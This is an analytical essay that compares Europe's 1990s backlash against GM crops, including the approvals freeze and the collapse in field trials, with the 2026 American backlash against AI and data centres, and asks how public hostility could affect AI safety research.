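# How a public backlash against AI could change AI safety research: evidence from Europe's GM crop controversy

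## What was the European GM controversy, and why compare AI with it?

A genetically modified (GM) crop is one whose genes scientists have changed in the laboratory, usually by inserting a gene from another organism. Most GM crops that farmers grow either make their own insecticide, using a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (hence "Bt maize"), or survive a weedkiller that destroys the weeds around them. American farmers began sowing these crops on a large scale in 1996. In the European Union, the same crops met a backlash, meaning broad and organised public opposition that changes what politicians, companies or funders do. Supermarkets dropped GM ingredients, governments approved no new GM crops from about 1998 to 2004, activists destroyed experiments, and companies and scientists left.

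Much of the research on a GM crop has to happen outdoors. In a field trial, researchers plant a small authorised plot, usually with the GM plant beside its unmodified counterpart. They measure yield, pest damage, effects on insects and soil life, and how far the pollen travels, none of which they can study properly in a greenhouse. They also analyse the harvest. The New Atlantis' *European and American Views on Genetically Modified Foods* describes how the European Food Safety Authority, the EU's scientific agency for food risks, checks applications for toxins, nutrients, chemical composition, possible allergens and effects on the environment. Field trials supply much of that evidence. The same plot of maize can therefore serve both the company that wants to sell the seed and biosafety research, the study of whether GM crops harm health or the environment, so opponents who stopped a trial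 could also stop some of the research into the dangers they feared.

### From the first soy cargoes to the national opt-outs

Few Europeans took any interest in GM technology before 1996. *Go Mobilize*, which grew out of a 2023 summer project at the Existential Risk Alliance, studied the GM protests and found that most of the public in the mid-1980s did not know what the technology was, and that Europe had essentially no rules on it until 1990.

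In March 1996 the British government conceded that mad cow disease had probably passed to people through beef, after years of official reassurance. Some months later the first American GM soy arrived in Europe, mixed with ordinary soy. On 1 November 1996 the French newspaper *Libération* linked the two stories in a front-page headline warning of "mad soya".

The French government's support for GM crops was unsteady over the next three years. The dates here come from *The GMO case in France* by Kuntz, a plant scientist who favours GM crops and is openly hostile to their opponents, so his chronology is more trustworthy than his descriptions of them. In December 1996 the European Commission authorised a Bt maize on a French recommendation. Two months later the French prime minister refused to let farmers grow it, and the chairman of the national risk assessment committee resigned the next day.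 A new government allowed the maize in November 1997 but froze GM rapeseed and beet, citing the risk that they would spread in the environment. French farmers grew 1,500 hectares of GM maize in 1998. By June 1999 the same government wanted a halt to all new approvals.

Supermarkets had moved faster. Iceland, a small British chain, announced in 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand food, and the large chains had followed by the spring of 1999. Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, argues that the chains were mostly protecting their market position against competitors and that safety had little to do with it. But people in his focus groups took the withdrawals as proof that they had been right to worry. One commented, "We've been eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us."

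In June 1999 the French and Greek governments, backed by five others, formed a minority large enough to block any vote on a new GM crop. This minority was the core of the de facto moratorium, a freeze on approvals that no law had ordered. The moratorium lasted until the EU had stricter rules in place, through a 2001 directive on releasing GM organisms and 2003 regulations on food, feed and labelling. Approvals resumed in 2004, but very few were for crops that European farmers could plant. Romanian farmers sowed 137,000 hectares of GM soy in 2006 but had to give it up when their country joined the EU in 2007. Since 2015, Directive 2015/412 has allowed national governments to ban the growing of an EU-approved GM crop without showing that it is dangerous. Germany, France and Poland were among the countries that did so.

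The controversy left the EU with little GM farming. In *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops*, Lucht (2015), who works for a Swiss industry association, reports that the EU grew 143,000 of the world's 181.5 million hectares of GM crops in 2014. Most of this was in Spain, and all of it was one type of Bt maize. Yet the EU also imported about 30 million tonnes of soy products a year for animal feed, less than 15% of it certified GM-free. The dispute was still going on in January 2026, when the campaign group Testbiotech (2026) attacked EU plans to loosen the rules for plants made with newer techniques such as gene editing.

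### How far public opinion moved

The best figures come from Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey, which asked about biotechnology in 1996 and again in 1999, when it covered 16,082 people. Interviewers asked whether GM food was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether it should be encouraged. Gaskell's group counted people as opponents if they found it useless, risky and unacceptable and did not want it encouraged. It counted people as supporters if they found it useful and acceptable and wanted it encouraged, whether or not they thought it risky. It excluded anyone with a different combination of answers or a missing answer.

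| Country | Opposed to GM food, 1996 (%) | Opposed to GM food, 1999 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 51 | 81 |
| France | 46 | 65 |
| Britain | 33 | 53 |
| Belgium | 28 | 53 |
| Germany | 44 | 51 |
| Spain | 20 | 30 |
| Netherlands | 22 | 25 |
| Austria | 69 | 70 |

These numbers follow from the support levels in *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006). *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018) and *Go Mobilize* both give a figure of 51% for Britain in 1999. This seems to be a mistake in the text of Mohorčich (2018), whose table has 53%.

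A more serious problem is that the percentages describe only the "decided public", roughly half of the people interviewed, and Gaskell and colleagues warn against reading them as the views of Europeans in general. For the EU as a whole, opposition rose from 39% to 53% of the decided public, but only from 20% to 24% of all respondents. Support among all respondents changed much more, falling from 32% to 21% if one adds up the two kinds of supporter in Gaskell's table. British polling showed a similar pattern. The Taipei Times (2003) reported that the pollster MORI had found opposition steady at about half the electorate from 1996 onwards, while support dropped from above 30%.

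The headline figures exaggerate how many people turned against GM food, though support for it did collapse. That loss of support may have mattered just as much in practice, because a minister who approved a GM crop in 1999 would have annoyed many voters and pleased very few.

The hostility was also narrow. In the same 1999 survey, Europeans were warm towards genetic testing and GM medicines and roughly neutral about GM crops in the field, but they disliked GM food.

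### What the opponents objected to

Campaigners' first objections were environmental. They feared that GM plants would cross with wild relatives or a neighbour's crop, that insecticidal (Bt) maize would kill harmless insects, and that weedkiller-resistant crops would lead farmers to spray more. There was an early alarm about monarch butterflies, but most types of Bt maize turned out to pose a negligible risk to them, though the type France had approved first posed a higher one. Weeds that resist the weedkiller did spread in American fields.

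Opponents also had objections that no safety test could have answered. One was about control of seed, which for some was the main complaint. Companies hold patents on GM seed and license it to farmers, often along with a matching weedkiller from the same firm. Dominique Voynet, the French environment minister who pushed for the freeze, said in 2000 that she was less worried about health or the environment than about farmers' independence from large food companies. A Greenpeace representative told a French public debate in 2002 that his organisation was not afraid of GM crops: "We are only convinced that it is the wrong solution."

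Gaskell concluded that the wider public cared more about food safety and choice than about the environmental issues that activists stressed. People had no say in whether they ate GM food, since unlabelled GM soy was already in processed food. They also saw no benefit to themselves, because the first GM crops made farmers' work easier but left the food looking and tasting the same. A British government study in 2003 also found no current benefit to consumers. Many people thought GM food was unnatural, and even half of those who supported it agreed that it threatened the natural order.

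Another objection was that the people vouching for GM food could not be trusted. Governments were promoting biotechnology as an industry while also regulating it, and many scientists who defended it on television had commercial ties. Mad cow disease, and in France a scandal over HIV-infected blood products, had left people with little trust in official assurances. This objection could be reasonable even if GM food was perfectly safe.

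### The dispute over safety

Most scientific bodies that have looked at the question hold that the GM foods on the market are no riskier than conventional food. The New Atlantis lists the World Health Organization, the Royal Society, the American Medical Association and the French, Italian and American academies of science among them. The French academy said in 2002 that it saw no objective reason to prolong the moratorium.

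*No scientific consensus on GMO safety* (Hilbeck, Binimelis and colleagues, 2015), a statement with more than 300 signatories, is the main published dissent. The signatories argue that the evidence is too limited and contradictory to declare GM crops in general either safe or unsafe. They point out that nobody has run epidemiological studies of people who eat GM food, and that such studies would be very hard in North America, where nobody labelled or tracked the food. They also object that companies fund much of the research, and that outside scientists who want seed to study may have to sign contracts that give the developer a say over publication.

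The scientific bodies have the better case on whether approved GM foods have harmed those who eat them. Enormous numbers of livestock have eaten GM feed without visible ill effects, and the dissenters' evidence is mostly contested animal studies. Their complaint about access is harder to dismiss, because a safety finding persuades more people when someone other than the seller can repeat the test.

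### Why people compare AI with GM crops

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and safeguards against misuse. It also includes evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Research capacity is the money, people, computing power and access to AI models available for this work, and research priorities are the questions researchers use that capacity to study.

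Evaluating an AI model is somewhat like running a field trial of a crop. Both produce evidence about a product's dangers, and outsiders can only do either properly if they have access to the product. It seems fair to infer that a backlash against AI could disrupt safety research along with other AI work, as the GM backlash disrupted field trials. The inference has limits, because evaluations don't take place in fields that protesters can enter, and a public that fears AI may want more safety research.

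The comparison dates back to at least November 2017, when experts warned of a "GM-style" backlash in a *Guardian* article that Hobson reprints in *Stop the Robots*. The best-known version came in September 2018 from the physicist Jim Al-Khalili, then newly elected president of the British Science Association. *Why a Top Scientist Thinks AI Could Face a Massive Public Backlash* (Laursen, 2018) quotes him on "a real danger of a public backlash against AI". Al-Khalili feared that regulation would come too late and that public services would then fail to make full use of the technology, which could widen inequality, but he did not raise safety research.

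Later writers have used the analogy for different purposes. *Go Mobilize* studied the GM protests for tactics that might help bring about a pause in AI development. It chose GM crops because powerful companies backed both technologies and neither had produced an obvious disaster before the protests began. A commentary in Reason, a libertarian magazine, treats nuclear power and genetic engineering as warnings of the harm public fear can do. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher writing in GeekWire in 2026, thinks the pessimists "bet on the wrong half" of the analogy, because the anti-GM movement was loud but people lost interest and the product is now everywhere. He is right about American fields and European animal feed, but not about European farmland, where the restrictions on growing GM crops outlasted much of the public anger that produced them.

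A public backlash against AI has become less hypothetical in 2026. *An AI hate wave is here* (Axios, 2026) reported a record number of cancelled data centres in the first quarter of 2026, amid local resistance. The geography differs from that of the GM controversy, though. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes a nine-country survey in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said that AI already harms society, compared with 35% in continental Europe.

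Four possible effects of a backlash matter most for AI safety research. First, it could shrink or expand safety research and push it towards whatever the public fears most. Second, it could change evaluator access, meaning what a developer lets outside testers see or use, from the public product to unreleased models and internal records. Companies under attack may restrict this access, or lawmakers may force them to expand it. Third, it could affect international competition, because opposition in one country may send AI development to another, much as the EU came to import GM soy that its own farmers may not plant. Finally, it could affect public-sector expertise, the specialist knowledge of government bodies and publicly funded researchers who do not depend on the companies they assess. If those people leave, a government can still write rules for AI, but it will have to rely on the companies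 to tell it whether the rules work.

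## How much of the decline in European GM research did the backlash cause?

According to the European Commission's *GMO field trials in Europe and worldwide*, companies and research institutes filed 264 field trial notifications in the EU in 1997 and 56 in 2002. Researchers must send a notification to an EU country before they plant a GM crop outdoors, and the yearly count is the standard measure of GM research activity. The drop came during the worst years of the controversy, but it could have had other causes, since companies also give up on technologies that disappoint them and firms that merge cut duplicate projects. If European GM research would have shrunk anyway, its decline is a poor guide to what a backlash could do to AI research.

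### How the moratorium worked

EU law treated testing a GM crop and selling one as separate decisions. Anyone who wanted to run a trial notified the authorities of the country where it would take place, and they decided whether to allow it. Selling the crop required EU-wide approval, which a large enough group of governments could block. The de facto moratorium stopped approvals for sale but did not apply to trials.

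No new GM crop had won approval since October 1998. In June 1999, the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg agreed to suspend every application until a stricter EU directive was in force (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004, *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*). The ministers wanted the directive to cover labelling and traceability (the ability to follow a GM ingredient through the supply chain) as well as safety. Lheureux and Menrad date German and Belgian support for the suspension to October 2001. Companies kept applying, and in September 2003 the Commission had 21 applications waiting, seven of them left over from the old directive.

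Research stayed legal throughout, but companies lost their main reason to pay for it. A new GM crop needs eight to twelve years of work before it reaches the market, including five or six years of field trials. A company that planted a trial in the spring of 2000 was collecting data for an application that ministers had said they would not consider, and it could not tell how long the wait would be. *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials*, from the Commission's research news service CORDIS, reported that twelve of the fifteen governments had missed the October 2002 deadline for putting the new directive into national law. Large companies had filed about 65% of all field trial notifications up to 2001, so the number of notifications was bound to follow commercial prospects closely.

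### The trial counts

In the European Commission's series, notifications rose steadily from 1991 to a peak of 264 in 1997, fell steeply after 1998 to 56 in 2002, and recovered to 111 in 2007. But part of that recovery came from countries that had joined the EU since 2004, which received 31 of the 2007 notifications, including 14 in Romania. The fifteen older members received roughly 80, less than a third of their 1997 total.

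Other sources give slightly different peaks. GMWatch's *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*, a campaign site's copy of a 2003 report in *Nature Biotechnology*, gives 254 notifications in 1998, 61 in 2001 and an estimated 33 in 2002. The figures differ partly because people count different things. Lheureux and Menrad counted only plants and got 61 for 2001, while a statement by the EU's research commissioner included other organisms and gave 88. The figures also depend on when someone consulted the database, since early figures for 2002 were estimates. A notification is only an application, and even an approved trial may not go ahead. The British authorities approved a GM rapeseed trial in 2003 that nobody ever planted. But in every version, notifications fell by at least three quarters.

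Applications for GM field trials had been falling again since 2009, according to Farmers Weekly's *Number of GM field trials in Europe in decline*, and researchers had filed 41 by May 2012, 30 of them in Spain. Testbiotech's *Field trials of plants derived from new genetic engineering* (2024) reports that by 2023 there were "only very few" trials a year. It counts gene-edited plants separately and finds about 40 trials of them in the EU and Britain between 2016 and April 2024, or around five a year. Europe once started more than 250 trials a year and now starts only a handful, even when gene-edited plants are included.

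The crops in the trials changed too. Rapeseed fell from 21% of notifications before 2002 to 3% in the following years, and sugar beet fell from 16% to 1%. Maize's share more than doubled, to 57%. Rapeseed and beet can cross with wild relatives in Europe, while maize has none there. Developers had moved to less controversial crops, which lowered the risk of GM plants spreading but meant that Europe collected very little new field evidence on the crops for which spreading was a serious concern.

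### The 2003 survey

Between February and April 2002, Commission researchers used questionnaires and personal interviews to survey universities, public research centres, small biotech firms and large companies about their GM research. Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology* (2003), which reprints the Commission's announcement, reports that 39% of all respondents had cancelled GM research projects in the previous four years. Among private firms, the figure was 61%.

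Respondents most often blamed cancellations on the unclear legal situation, followed by low public acceptance and an uncertain market. CORDIS reports that about 22% of respondents named legal uncertainty as their main reason for cancelling, but the wording leaves unclear whether this means 22% of everyone surveyed or 22% of those who had cancelled something. If it means everyone surveyed, legal uncertainty was the main reason for more than half of those who had cancelled.

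This evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. The announcement did not give the number of respondents. They worked on GM crops, and a manager who has dropped a project may prefer to blame politicians than to admit that the plant performed poorly. Companies also routinely cancel projects, so without a figure for the early 1990s, or for American firms in the same years, it is hard to know how unusual 61% was. The survey also counted a firm that dropped one project out of fifty the same as one that closed its whole programme.

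The survey is more useful for showing how the damage happened. The three reasons depend on one another. Public hostility encouraged ministers to suspend approvals, and the suspension left the law unclear. Companies facing hostility, unclear law and a supermarket boycott could hardly forecast their sales. A respondent who named legal uncertainty was therefore probably describing an indirect effect of the backlash.

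### Would the trials have dwindled anyway?

In the United States, where many of the same companies were developing the same crops without a comparable backlash, trials did not collapse. GMWatch's copy of the *Nature Biotechnology* report gives a figure of 900 to 1,100 American trials a year at the time, and the European Commission's figures show the highest numbers between 1998 and 2002. American trials peaked at 1,141 in 2002, when European trials were at their lowest, and fell to 867 in 2007.

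American researchers had to file every year, while one European notification could cover several years and several sites, so the 2002 counts don't show that Americans did twenty times as much research as Europeans. The average European notification lasted 2.6 years in the 1990s and about 3.8 years under the new directive, so researchers needed fewer of them for the same amount of research. Multiplying the yearly counts by these averages shrinks the fall between 1997 and 2007 from 58% to about 40%. The longer durations don't explain the low of 2002, because all of that year's notifications still came under the old directive.

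The trends are easier to compare than the levels, because Europe and the United States each counted trials in much the same way from year to year. But some companies moved their trials out of Europe, which may have raised the American numbers. Comparing the trends may therefore exaggerate how much research the world lost, though not how much Europe lost.

Trials also held up much better in some European countries than in others. In this table, the earlier figures come from Lheureux and Menrad and the later ones from the European Commission.

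| Country | Notifications, 1991–2001 | Notifications, late 2002–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| France | more than 500 | 73 |
| Italy | 272 | 6 |
| Britain | 209 | 6 |
| Spain | 180 | 162 |

The later period is only half as long, so trials in Spain became more frequent while they almost ended in Italy and Britain. Spain required a new notification every year, which inflates its total, but it also had over two fifths of the EU's trials on a measure that corrects for this by multiplying years by sites. Spaniards were among the Europeans least opposed to GM food, their government had not joined the blocking group, and their farmers were already growing Bt maize, so a seed company could still expect to sell GM seed there.

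Britain fits this pattern less well. Its government had not joined the blocking group either, and in 2002 British opinion leaned slightly in favour of growing GM crops. The supermarkets' boycott and the destruction of trials probably did more damage to research there than the ministers' agreement.

Medical biotechnology is another comparison, because Europeans kept supporting it. In the 2002 Eurobarometer survey, every member state supported genetic testing for inherited diseases and even the cloning of human cells and tissues, but only Spain, Portugal, Ireland and Finland supported GM food. A general European dislike of biotechnology therefore does not explain well what happened to crops. Counts of medical research projects would make the comparison more convincing, since attitudes alone do not show that medical research did well.

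In the same survey, support for GM crops fell between 1996 and 1999 but then rose a little in most countries by 2002, just as the trials were disappearing. The ministers' suspension was still in place, so the number of trials seems to have followed policy rather than current opinion.

The European Commission's review suggests that GM technology may have become less exciting to scientists as it matured. That could explain some of the slow decline in later years, including the decline in America. It is a poor explanation for a fall of 76% in three years, when American researchers were running more trials than ever.

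Mergers probably don't explain most of the decline either. DuPont completed its purchase of the seed company Pioneer in 1999, Novartis and AstraZeneca combined their agricultural businesses to form Syngenta in 2000, and Bayer bought Aventis CropScience in 2002. But these firms were international, so if mergers had been the main cause, American trials should have fallen too.

The case that research would have declined without the backlash is stronger for quality traits, which change the crop itself (such as its starch, oil or nutrients) instead of making it easier to farm. Lheureux and Menrad found that European trials of these crops had been declining since 1995, before most of the public took any interest, and that the same was happening in the United States. The crops were expensive to produce and to keep separate from ordinary ones. Some of those trials would have ended without any backlash.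 But even if quality traits had disappeared completely, the total number of traits in European trials would have fallen by only 18%.

If trials in the fifteen older EU countries had followed the American pattern, staying roughly level until 2002 and then falling by 24% by 2007, those countries would have received about 200 trial notifications in 2007. They actually received about 80. By this crude estimate, almost all of the fall up to 2002, and about two thirds of the fall up to 2007, was specific to Europe.

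Some causes of the decline were specific to Europe but did not result from the backlash. For example, the switch from one directive to another probably deepened the low of 2002. But apart from the backlash, no factor specific to Europe seems both large enough and well enough timed to explain most of the fall. Lheureux and Menrad attribute it "mainly" to the moratorium, while the Commission's later review says only that the moratorium was possibly the cause. Lheureux and Menrad's view looks closer to the truth for the years up to 2002. The evidence is much thinner for the decline after 2009, and it would be rash to put a number on the backlash's share.

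If this is right, a freeze on new AI products could shrink AI research that is funded in order to sell something, even if the research itself remained legal. The inference is weaker for AI safety research that philanthropists or governments fund.

### Did Europe lose useful inventions?

Fewer trials do not necessarily mean fewer good crops. Gelinsky and Hilbeck (2018) make this objection in *European Court of Justice ruling regarding new genetic engineering methods scientifically justified*. Scientists and journalists had said that strict rules endangered Europe's ability to innovate and would deprive it of crops that need fewer chemicals. Gelinsky and Hilbeck replied that none of these claims "can be backed up with rigorous science". Hilbeck had led the 2015 statement that disputed the consensus on GM safety.

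People who doubt that the backlash caused the decline find their best evidence in North and South America. Developers there have worked under light regulation for decades, yet 99% of GM plant types still resist either a weedkiller or insects, and nearly all of them are soy, maize, cotton or rapeseed. If Europe had been more welcoming, it might just have developed more crops like these.

The evidence that trials fell still stands, but the objection weakens the further claim that Europe missed out on valuable crops, because nobody can observe the crops that would have existed. In its 2003 study, the Commission predicted that fungus-resistant wheat and virus-resistant sugar beet, among other crops, would reach the market between 2008 and 2012. By the end of 2007, neither had entered the late-stage trials that come before a sale. The backlash may have stopped them, or they may never have been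 close to working. The American record is also an imperfect test, since developers there had lost Europe as a place to sell new kinds of seed too.

Some evidence suggests that the legal uncertainty harmed science itself. Lheureux and Menrad cite a 2003 analysis of publications which, combined with the Commission's study, links this uncertainty to a decline in research papers on plant biotechnology. They worried that if the law became more favourable, Europe would no longer have the knowledge to benefit.

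### Why the effects outlasted the moratorium

The Fraunhofer Institute, which had helped to run the 2003 survey, expected "another surge in field tests" once the new directive had settled the law (CORDIS, *Strong decrease in field trials with genetically modified plants in the EU*). Trials did increase, but they peaked at less than half the 1997 level. A company that had stopped work in 1999 had nothing ready to test in 2004, and small firms that had left GM research had little reason to return. The new directive also made trials more expensive to prepare and monitor. After 2015, a company that won EU approval still faced national bans on growing its crop.

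The law also turned out to cover techniques that did not exist when the EU wrote it. The 2001 directive defines a GM organism largely by how it was made. Gene editing, which took off after scientists described the CRISPR method in 2012, can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point without leaving in a gene from another species. Breeders have long used radiation or chemicals to change DNA at random, and the directive exempts the resulting plants because of their safety record. In July 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that this exemption did not extend to gene editing. A gene-edited plant therefore needed the same approval as any other GM crop, even if breeding could have produced the same change.

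Gelinsky and Hilbeck defend the ruling because small edits can have unintended effects, and they complain that critics described regulation as a ban. They are right that the court didn't ban anything, but the ministers hadn't banned research in 1999 either, and most of the trials still disappeared.

The EU has now loosened these rules. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament adopted a law on "new genomic techniques", the EU's term for gene editing and similar methods. The law is Regulation (EU) 2026/1388 (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, *Update on gene editing in agriculture in the EU*). It creates two categories of plant (Europe Sun, *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*). Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could have produced will count as conventional once the authorities have checked that they qualify. Plants with larger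 or more complex changes will still need a risk assessment and approval under the GM rules. The law will apply two years after it enters into force.

At Parliament's request, the easier category excludes plants engineered to tolerate weedkiller or make their own insecticide, the two traits Europeans were arguing about in the 1990s. Gene-edited plants with either trait will still fall under the GM rules. Regnault-Roger and colleagues add that the reform offers no new route for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms. GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* reported in September 2026 that a coalition of plant breeders, farmers and food businesses had asked the court to review the reform.

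England relaxed its rules earlier, after Britain had left the EU, in steps described in the High Court judgment *Beyond GM & Ors v Secretary of State* (Johnson, 2026). In 2022 ministers exempted "precision bred" plants, meaning those with changes that traditional breeding could have produced, from some of the GM rules so that researchers could run trials more easily. A 2023 Act and 2025 regulations then created a way to sell these plants without compulsory labels on the food.

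Beyond GM, a campaign group, took the government to court over the lack of labels on gene-edited products, together with two organic farmers and a food journalist. They argued that they could no longer reliably avoid these products, much as people had complained about unlabelled soy in the 1990s. In June 2026 the judge ruled that the government had made the 2025 regulations unlawfully. *Minister misled on gene editing labelling rules* (Case, 2026) explains that officials had given the minister wrong advice about his powers to require labelling and traceability. The ruling left open what should happen to the regulations, and *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing* (Case, 2026) reported that the court would consider this in November. By then, according to GMWatch's *Court papers reveal Defra's secret bid*, a new minister had decided to keep the policy of not requiring labels,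 and the campaigners had brought a second case.

Trade with the EU may matter more than either case. British negotiators wanted an exception for gene-edited crops in a new agreement on food trade, according to *High Court ruling on gene editing puts SPS deal at risk* (Clarke, 2026). They obtained a temporary one. England can keep its precision breeding rules until 2028, about when the EU's stricter version is due to apply, according to *Has agri-food innovation taken a bullet?* (Morrison, 2026). A crop that enters field trials now is unlikely to be ready for sale before then, and breeders do not yet know which rules they will face afterward.

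## What form has the backlash against AI taken so far?

In 2026 the backlash against AI has been most visible in the United States, and most of it concerns data centres, the buildings full of computers used to train and run AI models. Opposition to data centres overlaps with fear of AI itself and is easily confused with it, but plenty of people who object to a data centre near their home also use chatbots. A third kind of hostility, towards AI safety researchers, comes from political campaigners and has little to do with data centres or fear of AI.

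### Concern about AI in general

Americans were worried about AI before the protests began. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) asked 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel more excited or more concerned. Of those surveyed, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% felt both equally.

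Pew first asked this question, with slightly different wording, in November 2021, when 37% were more concerned. The figure rose from 38% in December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 52% by August 2023, and has barely moved since. But some fears have kept growing. For example, 71% now expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

Another survey also found little recent change. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports on interviews with 1,320 adult citizens between 16 June and 19 July. 39% expected AI's impact on the country over the next ten years to be negative and 18% expected it to be positive, statistically the same as in the spring. Most respondents (68%) thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

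However, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports a clear fall in AI's popularity. In surveys by Boudreau's organisation, Navigator Research, the share of people who viewed AI favourably fell from 49% in December 2025 to 42% in September 2026, while the share who did not rose from 41% to 51%. These results may not conflict, because someone who was already "more concerned than excited" in 2023 can come to like AI much less without changing their answer to Pew's question. Annenberg's two surveys were also only about four months apart.

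People haven't stopped using AI. Boudreau found that 55% of Americans used it at least once a week, and Annenberg found that the heaviest users were the least gloomy about its effects. Some protesters want to stop or slow the technology, and marched under the name "Stop the AI Race" in July 2026. Half the country is worried about AI, but those people don't necessarily agree with the protesters.

### Opposition to data centres

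Opinion about data centres has moved much faster. The largest change is in polling by Heatmap Pro, the research arm of an energy news site. The share of its respondents who opposed having a data centre built near their home rose from 42% in September 2025 to 51% in February 2026, according to Futurism. By August it was 75%, with more than six in ten strongly opposed, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). The August poll surveyed 2,045 registered voters between 8 and 13 August.

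Other pollsters found the same trend at lower levels:

| Pollster | Earlier opposition to a local data centre | Latest opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | 42% (September 2025) | 75% (August 2026) |
| Navigator Research | 32% (December 2025) | 58% (September 2026) |
| Annenberg | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |

Measured opposition to data centers depends heavily on how pollsters ask. In a Gallup survey from 2 to 18 March, 71% opposed "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence" (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Annenberg found only 49% opposed at about the same time. One likely reason is that Annenberg's respondents could say that they neither supported nor opposed the idea, as a quarter did in its summer survey. *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (National Security Institute, 2026), a University of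 Virginia project, asked more than 3,200 adults nearly the same question as Gallup, but with a "no opinion" option, and found 65% opposed.

Some polls have found support for data centres. In May, Napolitan News (2026) reported that 49% of voters favoured a local data centre and 40% did not, after the pollster told them what one does. In July, Morning Consult asked 2,202 registered voters to imagine a project that disclosed its electricity use, paid for the electrical infrastructure it needed and went through a public review. According to ARI (2026), an advocacy group, 58% would let it go ahead and 24% would stop it. Listing three safeguards and no drawbacks naturally makes answers more favourable, but the result still suggests that many opponents object to the terms on which companies are building and could accept a data centre on better ones.

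For comparison, 53% of respondents in the same March Gallup survey opposed having a nuclear power plant in their area. That opposition has never exceeded 63% since Gallup started asking in 2001.

### Are people objecting to the buildings or to AI?

When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in April, half mentioned the resources that data centres use, naming water and energy equally often. About a fifth mentioned traffic, crowding and other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining reasons were worries about AI. A Fox News poll in July produced a similar ranking. In *American opposition to AI grows*, Alexander (2026) notes that energy and water came first and that dislike of AI was "far, far below those".

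People's stated reasons aren't always their real ones, so the National Security Institute ran an experiment that randomly assigned people to consider a data centre, a warehouse, a nuclear plant or a landfill. The researchers concluded that people judged the warehouse, nuclear plant and landfill on their own merits, but that their opinions of the data centre were judgments of the AI industry as a whole. Only 8% of the Americans who oppose data centres live near one, according to a consultancy's report covered by Fortune (2026), so most opponents can't be reacting to noise they have heard themselves.

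Annenberg's results, however, suggest that opposition to data centres reflects more than dislike of AI. Heavy users of AI were almost as likely to oppose data centres (60%) as people who never used it (64%). Opposition also rose by 12 points in four months while opinions of AI stayed the same.

People may be judging the companies, which would reconcile these findings. Someone can find a chatbot useful and still think that its maker is getting cheap land and tax breaks while other people pay more for electricity. That would explain why heavy users are as hostile as everyone else, and why the institute's respondents seemed to have the whole industry in mind. No poll here tests this explanation directly, but it fits the evidence better than the idea that the public has turned against AI as a technology.

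### Local groups and blocked projects

Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, provides the main count of organised opposition to data centres. Its first report, in 2025, found at least 142 activist groups in 24 states. The number had reached 396 by the end of that year, according to Fortune, and Data Center Watch (2026) counted 833 groups in 49 states by the end of March 2026. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) also reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion between January and March. The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026).

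These numbers are easy to misread because "blocked or delayed" covers both abandoned projects and ones that will open six months late. Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, pointed out that the tracker's first report included delays due to ordinary permitting. Some "blocked" projects had no local opponents, and the company had just withdrawn one proposal and submitted a similar one nearby. The 2026 figures may have the same problem. The dollar values are also large partly because data centres have become so expensive. The biggest American technology companies still plan to spend a record $725 billion on capital projects this year, most of it on data centres.

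The growth in the number of groups is harder to dismiss, even if many are small. Threats and violence aside, the groups have used the usual methods of local planning disputes, such as petitions, council meetings and lawsuits, and have campaigned for moratoria on building.

### The November 2026 elections

In the US midterm elections on 3 November, dozens of towns and counties voted directly on data centres. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 41 of these local measures, 21 of them in Ohio. Opponents of data centres won all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Voters in Granville, Urbana and several other Ohio towns approved outright bans, while others banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power. In some Ohio towns the bans won more than 70% of the vote. Ruddock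 (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counts 13 states where Trapnell counts 10, but describes much the same result.

Forty wins out of 41 is less representative than it sounds, because a town usually votes on a data centre only after somebody has organised against one. But national surveys suggest that these towns were not unusual. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which large majorities opposed having a data centre in their community, both nationally and in every closely fought Senate race.

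Many winning candidates had campaigned on the issue. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio for the Democrats, called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers". The new governor of Georgia wants to pause construction, and the new governor of Texas had called for a moratorium until the state legislature could pass restrictions. Leading the Future, a campaign fund whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, spent millions on candidates friendlier to AI. Ruddock thinks the spending achieved little.

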